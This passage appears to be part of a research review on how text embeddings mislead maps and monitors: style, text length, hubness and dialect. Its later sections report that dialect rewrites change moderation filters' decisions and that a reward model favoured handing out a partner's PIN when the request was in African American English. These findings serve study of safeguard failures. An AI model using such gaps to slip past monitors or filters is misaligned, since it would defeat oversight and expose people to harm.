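STEL tests which text on export controls matches the paper's style. The journal paper scores higher (-0.6 versus -1), which is correct. STEL-or-Content compares that journal paper with the blog post on interpretability, and the blog post scores higher (0.6 versus -0.6), which is wrong. The same embedding would therefore score 100 percent on STEL and zero on STEL-or-Content.

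K-means would sort these four texts by topic. But suppose all four are about interpretability, so the first coordinate separates only two subtopics, which are closer together at 0.2 and -0.2, while style has the same spread as before. The within-cluster sum of squares is then 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 for the split by style and 4 × 0.5² = 1 for the split by subtopic, so k-means sorts by style.

Style should therefore matter most where texts differ little in topic. A map of all AI research could have sensible large regions while its smallest clusters, inside a single subfield, partly reflect how formal the writing is. None of these studies tested this on a real map.

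### How general models score on style

STEB, a benchmark by Rivera Soto and colleagues, compares 40 models on style, including general embedding models, plain language models, models trained to embed style, and simple counts. Scores run from 0 to 100. The first column shows how well a model can tell whether two texts share an author or other style label, where 50 is chance. The second shows how well it finds other texts by the same author. The third covers tests like STEL-or-Content, which include a distractor that matches in content.

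| Model | Type | Same label? | Same author | Style against content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | Style | 73.1 | 77.6 | 19.8 | 50.8 |
| StyleDistance | Style | 66.2 | 49.6 | 44.0 | 49.3 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Plain language model | 70.5 | 63.2 | 24.2 | 48.7 |
| E5-large-v2 | General embedding | 64.7 | 49.9 | 15.8 | 41.8 |
| Short sequences | Counts | 64.5 | 51.0 | 13.7 | 41.5 |
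| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | General embedding | 52.8 | 35.2 | 23.1 | 34.7 |

E5-large-v2 does about as well as counting short sequences of characters and words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the best models on general benchmarks, is barely above chance at recognizing when two texts share a label. This weakness is understandable, because a search engine should find the right document regardless of who wrote it.

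DeBERTa is a language model trained to fill in missing words, and every such model in the benchmark beat every general embedding model. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* that predicting words requires information about style. Training for similarity of meaning may then weaken that information, which would also fit the exceptions in the Queneau experiment. The benchmark can't establish this, because the models differ in other ways too. A Qwen language model without embedding training scored only 36.6 overall, so the low score of Qwen's embedding model may come from the language model it was built on.

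To make an embedding follow style, trainers reverse the usual pairs. For StyleDistance, Patel and colleagues chose 40 features, such as active voice, contractions and emojis, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each, one with the feature and one without it or with less of it. A typical triplet has an active sentence about a handbag as the anchor a, an active sentence about tropical diseases as the partner p, and the handbag sentence in the passive as the wrong partner n. For an embedding function f, the loss for one triplet is:

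loss = max(0, ‖f(a) - f(p)‖² - ‖f(a) - f(n)‖² + 0.1)

The loss reaches zero only when the squared distance from the anchor to the sentence about diseases is at least 0.1 smaller than the squared distance from the anchor to the passive handbag sentence. In half the triplets, the wrong partner has different content from the anchor, so that the model also learns to compare styles across topics.

Training on these triplets together with natural examples raised the average STEL-or-Content score from RoBERTa-base's 0.05 to 0.29. The model did well on formality (0.72) but poorly on sentence complexity (0.25) and emojis (0.15). Although it was trained specifically to ignore content, it still matched sentences by content rather than style most of the time.

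Models trained to recognize authors also rely on topic. Rivera Soto and colleagues sorted one set of authorship tests by how much topic gives away the answer. STAR, a style model trained to recognize authors, fell from 88.4 on the easy pairs, where topic helps most, to 58.3 on the hard ones, where 50 is chance. CISR, which was trained on pairs of texts by the same author on different topics, fell from 79.4 to 65.6.

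### Is a hedge style or content?

All of these tests assume that a writer can change a text's style without changing its meaning. That is mostly true for contractions and emojis. But some linguists doubt that style and meaning can be separated, according to Wegmann and colleagues, whose own definition allows style to correlate with meaning as long as it doesn't mainly measure meaning. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin et al., 2022) describes two practices among researchers. Some treat features such as formality as style and meaning as content. Others define style by the data, so any attribute that varies between two collections can count, even whether a review is positive or negative.

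Emotional tone falls between style and meaning. Yamauchi and Aizawa found that emotion and sentiment, like meaning, were easiest to extract from the network's late layers. But the average directions that separated emotional tones were far from those for differences in meaning.

Sarcasm is harder still, and Patel and colleagues warn that it makes style hard to separate from content. For example, no neutral paraphrase of "Sure, a pause will fix everything" changes only the style. A rewrite can keep the literal claim, which the writer rejects, or state the opposite, which the writer means.

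Hedging matters more for a map of AI safety. "AI systems may escape human control" and "AI systems will escape human control" differ by one word. Someone studying tone would call the first cautious, while someone studying claims would say the two make different forecasts.

Embeddings barely register such differences. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences, using the embedding model MPNet and a version they retrained on negated and hedged sentences:

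| Message of the other sentence | MPNet | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Flat denial (warming is a hoax) | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Doubt (the evidence is too thin) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Emphatic agreement (warming is beyond doubt) | 0.78 | 0.85 |

MPNet placed the flat denial closest to the original sentence. The retrained model gives a more sensible order, but its score on general clustering tests fell from 43.7 to 36.9. In the retraining, Truong and colleagues treated a hedged sentence as a match for the original and a negated one as a mismatch, so the model learned that adding "probably" changes little.

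Researchers interpret high similarity between hedged and confident sentences in opposite ways. Truong and colleagues treat it as a flaw. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) used language models to make scientific statements sound more or less certain. The rewrites had a median cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals, which the paper took as a sign that they had kept the meaning.

A hedge can matter a great deal to a reader. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five language models decide whether to grant requests for access to a computer system, based on a stored note that misstated a user's clearance. When the note called the user an administrator without a hedge, the models wrongly granted 81 percent of the requests. When it included "probably", they granted between 0 and 40 percent.

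But some hedges don't express real doubt. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) cites research showing that speakers use markers of certainty to persuade. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that existing work on hedging doesn't distinguish performed hesitancy from real hesitancy. A journal author might write "may" out of convention where a blogger with the same opinion writes "will".

Someone who maps writing on AI risk therefore has to decide whether to keep hedges when removing style from the embeddings. Removing them would group writers who think a catastrophe is possible with those who think it is certain, but keeping them could separate a cautious academic from a blunt blogger who holds the same view.

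## Long texts that come out alike

A forum comment may have 20 words and a policy report 20,000, yet each becomes a single point on a map. Zhou, Dai and colleagues found in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models* (2024) that the embeddings of longer texts are more similar to one another, regardless of content. They call this *length collapse*. Xiao, Li and colleagues had already reported in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) that lengthening a document increases the similarity within it. They also found that how evenly a model spreads its embeddings depends on the lengths of its training texts.

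Length tends to vary with source and style. For example, tweets are shorter than most bill summaries. Some apparent effects of source or style may therefore be effects of length.

### Attention as repeated averaging

Zhou and colleagues trace length collapse to attention, the step in which a transformer updates each token's vector using the other tokens. The network scores every pair of tokens. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors from the whole text. Several of the models they tested repeat this step in 12 layers.

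Each coordinate of the token vectors has a constant part, its average over the text, and a varying part, each token's difference from that average. Suppose a text has two tokens with the values 1 and 3 in one coordinate. The constant part is 2 and the varying part is -1 and 1. If attention replaces each value with 0.75 of itself plus 0.25 of the other, the new values are 1.5 and 2.5. The constant part is still 2, but the varying part has halved, and a second layer with the same weights would halve it again. Zhou and colleagues compare attention to a low-pass filter, which lets the steady part of a signal through and weakens the rest.

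In a long text, each average includes more vectors, so the differences between tokens cancel out more fully. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on σ, the largest factor by which the attention weights can multiply the varying part (0.5 in the two-token example). This bound falls as the number of tokens rises, so each layer preserves less of what distinguishes the tokens of a long text.

The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the scores are independent and normally distributed, and it contains an error. Its upper limit on σ is the square root of the sum of all the squared attention weights. That root is at least 1, because each of the n tokens has n weights that add up to 1, so the squares of those weights add up to at least 1/n. Yet the published formula gives a value below 1 for any text of two or more tokens. The conclusion still holds, since standard results on random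 matrices imply that σ shrinks roughly as 1/√n when the scores are independent. Measurements on real models mostly agree with it. In the final layer, σ fell with length in four of the five models but rose in E5.

Weakening the varying part makes two texts alike only if their constant parts are already similar, which the argument has to assume. For models that use mean pooling, the argument depends mostly on this assumption, because averaging the final token vectors keeps the constant part and discards the varying part, however large it is. To support the assumption, Zhou and colleagues averaged the raw word vectors of BGE, a widely used embedding model, without any attention. Similarity still rose with length in all three collections they tried, so averaging many words is enough to produce some length collapse.

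### Reviews, summaries and shortened comments

Zhou and colleagues tested five models on a standard task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and grouped the reviews by length. Accuracy in percent, where guessing would give about 50, was:

| Model | Under 100 tokens | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 75.8 | 71.0 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| BGE | 75.6 | 69.7 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
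| E5 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| GIST | 62.2 | 60.9 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| ANCE | 59.8 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 53.7 | 53.7 |

The decline is consistent, but it can't show that length collapse is the cause. The long reviews aren't the same reviews as the short ones, and they may be harder to classify, because someone who writes 400 words about a film has room to praise the acting, complain about the ending and retell the plot. A classifier that didn't use embeddings might therefore also do worse on them. Running one on the same groups would help to separate the two explanations.

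A second experiment comes closer to holding content fixed. Zhou and colleagues had a language model shorten medical documents averaging 670 tokens, once to a few sentences (121 tokens on average) and once to a single sentence (37 tokens). In a two-dimensional plot of BGE's embeddings, the average distance from the origin was 0.9 for the originals, 1.6 for the longer summaries and 1.9 for the one-sentence summaries. But they made the plot with t-SNE, a projection method that, like UMAP, doesn't preserve distances reliably. A one-sentence summary also leaves out most of what a document says.

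The best evidence that longer texts get more similar embeddings comes from Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and calculated the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. From 10 words to 150, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE, and from 0.904 to 0.968 in DeBERTa, which has no embedding training. The commenters and topics were the same at every length, though the longer excerpts had more content.

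MPNet's values barely changed, staying between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend. So length collapse is not inevitable, at least for texts this short, and it also depends on the collection. When Liu and Shu repeated the exercise with answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, BGE's values were nearly flat.

Newer embedding models built on large language models show the same tendency at greater lengths. In one collection of long documents, Zhou and colleagues found that NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 gave an average similarity of 0.32 for documents under 1,000 tokens and 0.59 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. With another model, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, the average rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. Both comparisons again use different documents at each length.

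### Sharpening the attention weights

If attention averages too much, making each token's weights less even can help. Zhou and colleagues do this without retraining the model, by dividing the scores by a temperature τ below 1 before softmax turns them into weights. Suppose a text has two tokens, and each has a score of 1 for itself and 0 for the other. Softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which shrink the part that varies between the tokens to 46 percent of its size. With τ = 0.5, the scores become 2 and 0, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and 76 percent of the varying part remains.

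The average gain was 0.94 percent across 43 datasets and 1.10 percent on searches of long documents. These gains are relative, so they amount to less than one point on a 100-point scale. BGE's overall score rose from 50.28 to 50.63, but its clustering score, which matters most for a map, barely changed, from 45.80 to 45.79. E5's clustering score rose from 38.82 to 40.62.

The gains are weak support for the theory, though Zhou and colleagues see them as validating it. They tried seven temperatures and kept the best one for each model, which could explain part of such a small improvement. Sharper attention also changes the embeddings of short texts, so a higher score may not come from repairing those of long texts.

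### Length or changing content

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that embeddings end up close together because a model pools sentences with different meanings, not because the texts are long. They call the change of content within a text *semantic shift*.

They start with a text of k sentences whose embeddings all have length 1. If D is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the sentences, and the text's embedding is their average, then the average distance from that embedding to the sentences is exactly:

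1 - √(1 - D(k - 1)/k)

If all the sentences are identical, D and the result are both 0, however long the text is. If ten sentences are unrelated, with D = 1, the result is 0.68, which means the text's embedding has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to each sentence. The embedding of a report that covers ten unrelated subjects is therefore not close to the embedding of any of them.

To separate the effects of length and content, Gao and colleagues lengthened single sentences in three ways. They repeated a sentence up to ten times, joined it to the sentences that followed it, or joined it to random sentences from the same collection. On scientific abstracts embedded with a large version of BGE, all three methods brought the embeddings closer together, but ten random sentences had about three times the effect of ten repetitions. This is good evidence that content affects how close the embeddings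 are, even among texts of the same length.

Length may still have an effect of its own, because repeating text also reduced the distances between embeddings. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they compared "dog" repeated many times with "cat" repeated many times. The two embeddings became more alike as the repetitions increased, although neither text changed subject.

The measure of semantic shift also depends on length, because it multiplies the average distance between all pairs of sentences by the *sum* of the distances between neighbors. If every pair of sentences is 0.5 apart, ten sentences have a shift of 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, and twenty have 4.75. Since real documents seldom get longer by repeating themselves, the two explanations lead to much the same prediction for most maps.

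The papers differ more on whether crowding does harm. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 sentences as queries and checked whether their nearest neighbors stayed the same after lengthening the other texts. When they lengthened the texts by repetition, the top result stayed the same in 98 to 100 percent of cases, even though the embeddings had moved closer together. With BGE on the abstracts, it stayed the same in 57 percent of cases for ten random sentences and 42 percent for ten consecutive ones. They conclude that crowding harms retrieval mainly when semantic shift causes the crowding.

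That conclusion fits the repetition results but not the order of the other two figures, since random sentences have the larger shift. A likely reason is that consecutive windows overlap, so up to ten of them contain the query sentence, and the search can return a different one from the one the test expects. The test counts this as a failure, although a user looking for that sentence would probably be satisfied.

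Hara and colleagues explain that averaging usually loses less after contrastive training because the token vectors within a text cluster more tightly around their average. Across twelve models, tighter clustering went with higher benchmark scores (a rank correlation of -0.62 between spread and score). The weakening of the varying part, which Zhou and colleagues treat as damage, can therefore be useful. Tokens within a text can safely become alike as long as the averages of different texts stay apart. Hara and colleagues did not compare texts of different lengths, so their result doesn't show whether those averages stay apart in long reports.

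### Narrow cones and hubs

Embeddings are *anisotropic* when they cluster in a narrow cone instead of pointing evenly in all directions. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), Ethayarajh measured this in the language models BERT and GPT-2 in 2019 and found that even two random sentences looked similar. The width of the cone depends heavily on the model. Liu and Shu found that two random Reddit comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 in DeBERTa, 0.52 in BGE and 0.11 in MPNet, so a similarity of 0.5 would be unremarkable in BGE but high in MPNet.

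A model whose embeddings sit in a narrow cone can still perform well. Gao and colleagues found an average distance between sentences of 0.25 for E5-large and 0.84 for MPNet, yet the two perform comparably in practice. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites research showing that more evenly spread embeddings don't help on every task. If the shared direction raises all similarities by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But text length can cause it to raise some similarities more than others, which can change the ranking.

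Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, give a formula for this. They treat each token vector as a shared direction plus independent random noise. Averaging preserves the shared direction and shrinks the noise, so the expected similarity of two unrelated texts with m and n tokens is approximately:

cos ≈ 1 / ( √(1 + ρ/m) · √(1 + ρ/n) )

Here ρ is the squared length of the noise in a single token divided by the squared length of the shared direction. The similarity rises with both m and n.

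A second problem, *hubness*, occurs when a few points are among the nearest neighbors of many others. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains that points near the center of a dataset look closer to everything else. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cites 2010 work by Radovanović and colleagues that found hubs in many kinds of data, and notes that hubs can harm clustering and outlier detection.

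*HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case from a search for the ten best matches among 100,000 passages for each of 6,980 queries. With one experimental model, which took its embedding from a special first token, 97.45 percent of the passages appeared in no results. The 69,800 places in the results were too few to include every passage, but about 2,550 passages filled them all, appearing an average of 27 times each.

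### Brief posts and long reports

Length can turn a narrow cone into hubs, as in an imaginary collection of 100 forum posts of 20 tokens each and 10 reports of 2,000 tokens each. Half the posts and half the reports are about interpretability, and the rest are about export controls. Let ρ be 20 and the squared length of the shared direction be 1. Texts on the same topic also share a topic direction with a squared length of 0.2, and all these directions are perpendicular to one another.

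The squared length of a post's embedding is 1 + 0.2 + 20/20 = 2.2, and that of a report's is 1 + 0.2 + 20/2,000 = 1.21. The dot product is 1.2 for two texts on the same topic and 1 otherwise. For a post and a report on different topics, the cosine similarity is therefore 1/√(2.2 × 1.21) = 0.61. The full set is:

| Pair | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Two posts | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A post and a report | 0.74 | 0.61 |
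| Two reports | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Among texts of the same length, embedding similarity correctly ranks pairs on the same topic above pairs on different topics. The ranking goes wrong when lengths vary. A post on interpretability scores as more similar to a report on export controls (0.61) than to another post on interpretability (0.55), and two reports on different topics score as more similar than two posts on the same topic.

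If we list each text's ten nearest neighbors, every post's list consists of the ten reports, and every report's list consists of the nine other reports and one post. Each report therefore appears on every list but its own, while the 100 posts fill only ten places in total. UMAP builds its plots from lists like these, so it would start with little information about the posts' topics.

K-means is less affected here. With the embeddings scaled to length 1, the within-cluster sum of squares is 45.3 for a split by topic and 50.4 for a split by text length, so k-means would still split the texts by topic. The posts are so scattered that putting them all in one cluster reduces the sum only slightly. A stronger topic component would also correct the neighbor lists. If it had a squared length of 0.5, two posts on the same topic would have a similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.51 for a post and a report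 on different topics.

Real collections don't match this example exactly, because tokens are not independent and training also shapes the embeddings. Dense retrievers often favor short documents, which is the opposite of what the example suggests.

One remedy is *centering*, which subtracts the average embedding from every text. Removing the shared direction in the example lowers the similarity between texts on different topics to 0, while two posts on the same topic have a similarity of 0.17, so the neighbor lists follow topic. But Liu and Shu found that after centering DeBERTa's embeddings, similarity still depended on length, in a different way. It was 0.34 at 10 words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150, so very short and very long comments each formed their own group.

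Centering can reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu reanalyzed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who received a story idea from an AI wrote stories that were more alike than those of people who worked alone. After Liu and Shu centered the vectors and rescaled them to length 1, the stories written with AI ideas looked *less* similar in all three models. Those stories lay closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling magnified the remaining differences.

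### A finding that came from comment length

Liu (2026) withdrew one of his own results for this reason in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*. In August 2026 he had reported that conservative users of the forum r/AskConservatives began to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressive users of r/AskALiberal did not. He had measured the average cosine similarity of DeBERTa embeddings in a collection of six million comments.

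The conservatives' comments shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments have less similar DeBERTa embeddings, so similarity fell until 2022 and then leveled off. The statistical model extrapolated the fall past 2022, so the leveling off appeared as a rise in similarity caused by AI.

Liu and Shu tested this explanation with a placebo. They replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, from any user, forum or month, and ran the analysis again. The scrambled data reproduced 81 percent of the original difference between the two groups. When Liu switched to MPNet, sorted the comments into five bands by length and compared them only within each band, the difference almost vanished (0.04 standard deviations, p = 0.98).

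Longer texts can produce the same false result. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and DeBERTa similarity jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations. The placebo jumped even more, by 1.9 standard deviations on one site and 2.1 on the other.

The placebo takes little extra compute because it reuses embeddings the analyst already has. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that use embeddings to measure whether texts are becoming more alike. Twelve of these follow texts over time, and Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of the twelve adjusts its similarity scores for length.

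## The same message in two dialects

"I'm going to stay in my room" in Standard American English means the same as "Imma stay in my room" in African American English (also called African American Vernacular English or African American Language), a variety with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. The pair comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which found that language models are more likely to continue a text in Standard American English even when the text so far is in African American English. If an embedding model places such pairs far enough apart, a map can sort people by dialect when its reader expects it to sort by topic.

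### Matched pairs in EmbeddingGemma

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used EmbeddingGemma, a 300-million-parameter model, to measure how similar texts in Standard American English are to versions in other dialects. In one collection of texts, a program had applied grammatical rules to turn standard passages into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. In the other, people had rewritten African American English tweets in Standard American English. As controls, Yang added typos to the standard texts, changed their capitalization and translated them into six languages.

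In the rule-generated collection, all five dialects had an average cosine similarity above 0.98 with the standard text. The controls ranged from 0.659 to 0.978, so every dialect beat every control. The tweets gave a different order:

| Compared with the standard version of a tweet | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent of characters swapped | 0.956 |
| Characters inserted at about 5 percent of positions | 0.951 |
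| African American English original | 0.92 |
| About 15 percent of characters dropped | 0.840 |
| Translations | 0.534 to 0.872 |
| Capitalization changed | 0.702 to 0.786 |

Yang concludes that changing a text's dialect moves its embedding less than translating or misspelling it does. That holds for the rule-generated texts, but on the tweets, two kinds of typo moved the embedding less than dialect did.

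Neither collection isolates dialect perfectly. Rewriting by rule changes selected grammatical features and may leave most words unchanged, which would almost guarantee high similarity. A person who rewrites a tweet may also replace slang or clarify an ambiguous phrase, so the 0.92 probably reflects some changes in content as well as dialect. The tweets are still the better guide to what real users write.

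### What a cosine of 0.95 allows

When embeddings have length 1, the distance between two of them is √(2 - 2cos), where cos is their cosine similarity. A pair with a similarity of 0.95 is 0.32 apart, and a pair at 0.92, like Yang's tweets, is 0.40 apart. Unrelated texts in Yang's test had an average similarity of 0.41, which corresponds to a distance of 1.09, so the gap between dialects is small in a broad collection.

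In a narrow collection, such as thousands of requests for the same kind of help, two *different* messages might have a cosine similarity of 0.93. They would be 0.37 apart, which is only slightly farther than a dialect pair with a similarity of 0.95 and closer than one with a similarity of 0.92.

The effect on clusters also depends on whether dialect shifts every embedding in the same direction. Take 100 imaginary messages, each written in two dialects. The two versions of a message have a similarity of 0.95, and any two messages in the same dialect have a similarity of 0.93. The table shows how much two possible splits would reduce the within-cluster sum of squares:

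| Direction of the dialect shift | Reduction if split by dialect | Reduction if split by message, 50 in each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every message | 5.00 | 0.14 |
| Different (perpendicular) for every message | 0.05 | 0.09 |

If changing the dialect shifts every message's embedding in about the same direction, k-means splits the texts by dialect, even though each text's nearest neighbor is the same message in the other dialect. The messages differ from one another in many directions, so no split by message removes much of the variation, whereas a split by dialect removes the variation along the one direction all the pairs share. Real collections also have subtopics, so k-means could split them by subtopic instead.

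A threshold raises a similar problem. If the two versions of a message have a cosine similarity of 0.95, their embeddings are 18 degrees apart. If one version has a similarity of 0.60 to some reference text, the other's could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.82. A monitor that flags everything above 0.70 could flag one version and pass the other.

Some evidence suggests that the shift is consistent. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify which of the two dialects a health question was in from dense retrievers' embeddings, and the classifiers scored about 99 out of 100. But a linear classifier can succeed using a difference too small to affect clusters, and these classifiers may have relied on mistakes made by the program that produced the dialect questions.

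*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives stronger evidence, though from language models rather than embedding models. It averaged the differences between the two versions of 7,000 tweets into a single "dialect direction" for each layer. Adding that direction to the models' internal states shifted their preferences toward continuations that matched the text's dialect. If the differences had pointed in unrelated directions, averaging would have mostly canceled them out.

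Someone with parallel texts could check an embedding model by averaging the difference vectors between paired texts and comparing the length of that average with the length of a typical difference vector. The ratio would be 1 if the difference vectors were all identical and close to 0 if there were many of them and they were unrelated.

Direct tests of clustering by dialect are scarce. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) used word and sentence embeddings from Word2Vec, FastText and BERT to compare tweets with small sets of example tweets, and reported that the sets did "fairly well" on a clustering task. Those models are all much older than the ones behind today's maps, and no comparable test of a current embedding model seems to exist.

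### Health questions in African American English

The evidence on retrieval is better. Tang and colleagues built a search over 112,165 answers that doctors had given on a health website. They used patients' questions as queries and recorded where each question's own answer ranked. Each query's score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third.

They made three comparisons. First, a program rewrote 4,999 standard questions in African American English, three times each. Next, they compared 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as African American English with 659 real questions in the standard dialect. Finally, a language model translated the 647 questions into the standard dialect, and the researchers searched again. A positive number in the first two columns means that standard questions did better, and a positive number in the last means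 that translation helped:

| Retriever | Rule-generated gap | Gap between real questions | Gain from translating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | -0.004 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | -0.005 |
| BM25 (matches words, no embeddings) | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

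A gap of 0.05 would result if one answer in ten fell from first place to second. All the gaps in the first two columns are statistically significant except BGE's on real questions.

Tang and colleagues conclude that every retriever serves speakers of African American English worse. The first column shows a penalty for the rewritten questions, but the rewriting program made mistakes unrelated to dialect. It turned "my gum" into "for me gum" and sometimes replaced "I" with "she". The researchers acknowledge that such errors probably inflate the gap.

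The second column compares different patients with different complaints. The words that most distinguished the African American English questions included "she", "periods" and "baby", so part of the gap may come from which conditions people asked about.

Translation keeps the patient and the complaint fixed. It made no measurable difference for the OpenAI, Octen and Qwen models, and the confidence intervals rule out an average gain above about 0.014. For these models, most of the gap between real questions therefore probably comes from content. But a translation that lost medical details could hide a dialect effect, and Tang and colleagues warn that language models struggle to interpret African American English. Translation clearly improved retrieval for Nemotron and BGE, so dialect seems to hurt retrieval with some models.

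*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of dialect on final answers as well as on retrieval. Chen and colleagues tested an email assistant on 400 questions, both as originally worded and after a program had rewritten them in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English. Dialect lowered the accuracy of the answers by 3.0 percentage points on average, from about 93 percent, but lowered the share of searches that found the right email by only 0.9 points. Most of the loss therefore occurred after retrieval, when the language model read the question and wrote an answer. The retriever in this comparison, SPLADE, matches weighted terms rather than dense embeddings. The program also applied as many dialect features as it could, which Chen and colleagues describe as a deliberate worst case.

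### Safety filters

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English, and had GPT-5.4 translate each one into five dialects. One of the filters, LatentGuard, is a direct case of moderation by embedding. It compares a prompt's embedding with those of known harmful concepts and blocks the prompt if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Another, NSFW-T, is a classifier trained on labeled examples. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each one flagged:

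| Filter | Prompts | Standard | African American | Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentGuard | Harmful | 37.3 | 52.4 | 45.2 |
| LatentGuard | Harmless | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| NSFW-T | Harmful | 71.6 | 88.1 | 76.1 |
| NSFW-T | Harmless | 15.6 | 32.4 | 43.8 |

Both filters blocked more harmful prompts and more harmless ones when the prompts were written in African American English, much as if their thresholds had been lowered. LatentGuard's false alarm rate doubled, which is more worrying than what Kim and colleagues call its over-flagging of harmful prompts, since the filter is supposed to block those. In one example, NSFW-T's score for a harmless request for a photo of an unmade bed rose from 0.07 to 0.69 after translation, past its threshold of 0.5.

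The effect doesn't always go in that direction. NSFW-T's false alarm rate barely changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0 percent for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught 26.9 percent of harmful prompts in African American English and 25.4 percent in Jamaican English, compared with 30.0 percent of the standard versions.

To test whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar text in general, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until the embedding had moved as far as it did for the dialect version, as measured with CLIP, a model that embeds both text and images. The dialect prompts still changed the filters' decisions more, by up to 28 percentage points. This supports the idea that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, although shifts of equal size in CLIP may not be equal inside another filter.

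The prompts are machine translations and may exaggerate dialect features. Kim and colleagues translated them back and found negligible changes in meaning and toxicity, but this check can't show whether a real speaker would have written the prompts.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews studies of human-written tweets that also found dialect bias in trained classifiers. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. The bias came partly from the people who labeled the training data, who called fewer tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues told them the likely dialect. Embedding models don't learn from such labels, so this cause doesn't affect them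 unless someone trains a classifier on their embeddings.

### Second-language English

There seem to be no published tests of embeddings on text by second-language writers. The closest tests insert errors into fluent questions. *How You Ask Matters!* (2026) did this with a system that combined the dense retriever Contriever with a language model that answered the questions. In one setup on the SQuAD question set, accuracy fell from 27.6 percent to 24.4 percent with grammatical errors and to 17.6 percent with spelling errors. These figures combine the effects on the retriever and on the language model.

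Chen and colleagues also tested requests with grammar and word order like a language learner's, using the dense retriever BGE-M3. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.2 points depending on the language model that wrote the answer, and only the largest drop was statistically significant.

Real writers may fare worse than these tests suggest. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), which inserted four types of error into prompts for language models, cautions that actual second-language writing contains many more. Inserted errors also don't reproduce differences in vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that AI-text detectors misclassified non-native writers' essays as machine-written because the language was less varied. Those detectors measure how predictable a text is and don't compare embeddings, but their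 results show that fluent, correct writing can still be misclassified.

### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, so that the language model learns to produce answers people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and then used a program to convert the prompts and answers to African American English. On the converted text, the reward models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. One model preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in the standard dialect, but preferred an answer that gave out a PIN when the request was in African American English.

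In a separate test, Mire and colleagues compared the scores that the 17 models gave to the two versions of a text. On converted texts, all of them scored the standard version higher. On human-written texts, six scored the standard version higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts came without prompts, which is unusual input for a reward model, so the contrast may not be due to authorship alone. Yang also found unstable preferences in ten reward models, which tended to give higher scores to the standard dialect on algorithm problems and to African American English on planning problems.

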